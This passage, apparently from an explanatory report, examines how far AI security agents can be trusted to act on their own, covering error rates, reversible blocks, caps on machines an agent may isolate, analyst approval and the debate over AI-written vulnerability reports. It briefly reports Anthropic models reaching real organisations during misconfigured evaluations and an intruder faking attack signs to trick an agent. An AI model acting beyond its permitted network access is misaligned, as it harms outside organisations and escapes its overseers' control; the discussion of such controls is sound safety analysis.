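The reliability of an AI filter's choices can vary widely. In Xiong and Zhang's 2026 tests, about 56% of the warnings that SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 let through on the Java sample were true, compared with 96% on the C and C++ sample. A company that had tested only the C and C++ sample might allow automatic action that the Java result wouldn't justify. The tests covered judgements about code and didn't measure the damage a wrong action does.

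Closing an alert is also an automatic action, though people rarely think of it as one. On the OWASP benchmark, the same combination dismissed 22% of the vulnerable programs. A wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed until stolen data is offered for sale, whereas users complain within minutes if a server is isolated by mistake.

An action needs less evidence if it can be reversed. Suppose the agent blocks one outgoing connection for an hour and leaves the server running. A mistaken block now causes 5 units of loss instead of 50, and a correct one prevents 40 of the 50 units of loss, so the threshold falls from 50% to about 11%. A patch is reversible only if the old version still works afterwards, which it may not if the patch converts a database to a new format.

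Limits on scope matter because an agent's errors are often systematic. If it mistakes a new backup program for data theft, it may isolate every server that runs the program on the same night. A cap of, say, two machines an hour would reduce a company-wide outage to a minor disruption. The cap also makes it harder for an intruder to trick the agent into shutting down healthy servers by faking signs of an attack.

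The firewall or the deployment system has to enforce the cap, since an agent can misread or exceed its instructions. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Those models were being tested, but a defensive agent with the wrong network permissions could do the same.

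The same article describes Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, in which the model suggests a patch and a person has to review and approve it before anyone applies it.

Requiring an analyst's approval helps, but analysts also make mistakes. In a test by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts judged 83% of alarms correctly. Suppose half of an agent's proposed isolations are wrong, and an analyst judges 83% of both the correct and the incorrect proposals correctly. Approval would then raise the share of correct isolations from 50% to 83%, but it would also block 17% of the necessary ones. The gain would be smaller if the analyst read only the agent's summary, because the summary would repeat whatever mistake led to the proposal. Approval also takes time, and may take hours in the middle of the night.

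The safeguards work better together. An agent could impose a one-hour block by itself, under a cap, and wake someone to decide whether to isolate the server. The block limits the damage from delay, which makes it safer to check first.

### How strict should recipients be?

People who want a lower standard of evidence point out that a real flaw stays open while someone checks it. Attackers have AI too, and CISA warned in June that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. A project that closes every report lacking a working exploit will sometimes close one about a flaw that an attacker later uses.

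Some maintainers of GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, had banned AI-generated text in issue reports. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) argues that nearly all vulnerability reports are now AI-generated, so the ban amounts to refusing vulnerability reports altogether. Catanzaro thinks projects that keep the ban should no longer be considered suitable dependencies for GNOME.

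Defenders of the ban usually answer that a person should understand and rewrite the AI's report. Catanzaro replies that reporters are doing a public service. If a scan finds 100 flaws, few people would spend months rewriting the reports, and many would move on to another project or publish the flaws elsewhere.

Catanzaro also concedes many of the maintainers' complaints. The reports are too long and often exaggerate severity, and invented stack traces are "not the norm, but sadly also not uncommon". Even good reports can overwhelm volunteers if there are enough of them, and when a report includes a fix, someone still has to review that fix.

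The demand for a rewrite is the weakest part of the maintainers' position, because a model can also do the rewriting. A demand for a tested reproducer is much easier to defend. Catanzaro already counts validating the AI's claims as part of a reporter's work.

Filippo Valsorda is a cryptographer who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he explains that maintainers used to owe people who reported vulnerabilities a quick answer and public credit, which they didn't owe people who reported ordinary bugs. In return, vulnerability reporters gave them a rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready.

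Valsorda thinks neither half of this bargain is worth much now. Maintainers can run the models themselves, and so can attackers, who don't need a report to find the flaw. The hard part is working out which candidate flaws are real, and a stranger can't help much with that, so reading the security inbox is about as productive as reading a model's raw output.

The argument depends on everyone getting roughly the same results. The many duplicate reports sent to the Linux kernel support that, but curl's experience partly contradicts it. Aisle reported flaws that led to six CVE records after two leading companies' tools had found nothing, and the serious upload flaw also came from outside. Valsorda concedes in a footnote that not everyone can run the best models yet, and expects open models to catch up within one to three months.

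The upload flaw is also a counterexample to the claim about triage. An outsider found it but made the attack so easy to rerun that the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. Valsorda's argument is strong against reports that leave the checking to the maintainer, but much weaker when the sender has already done most of it.

Maintainers who want stricter rules say that unverified reports delay the fixes that matter. This can happen when a team receives more reports than it can investigate. Suppose a team receives 40 reports a week, four of them about real vulnerabilities, and has time for ten. If it can't tell them apart in advance, it will reach one real vulnerability a week on average. If it accepts only reports with a tested reproducer, and this removes 32 reports, including one of the real ones, the team can investigate the remaining eight and fix three real vulnerabilities a week instead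 of one.

If the same team had time for all 40 reports, the rule's only effect would be to make it miss one real vulnerability a week. How strict a project should be therefore depends on how much time it has and how accurate the reports are. A large company with paid reviewers can spend time on weak reports, but a project with five maintainers usually can't.

The rule also looks worse if the rejected flaw is the dangerous one. The team could reduce the risk of missing such a flaw by checking a few rejected reports each week, and in this example it has time for two.

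Valsorda had recently argued against curl's month without reports because ignoring a security report "feels viscerally wrong", but while writing the essay could no longer find an argument that answering reports was the best way to spend time protecting users.
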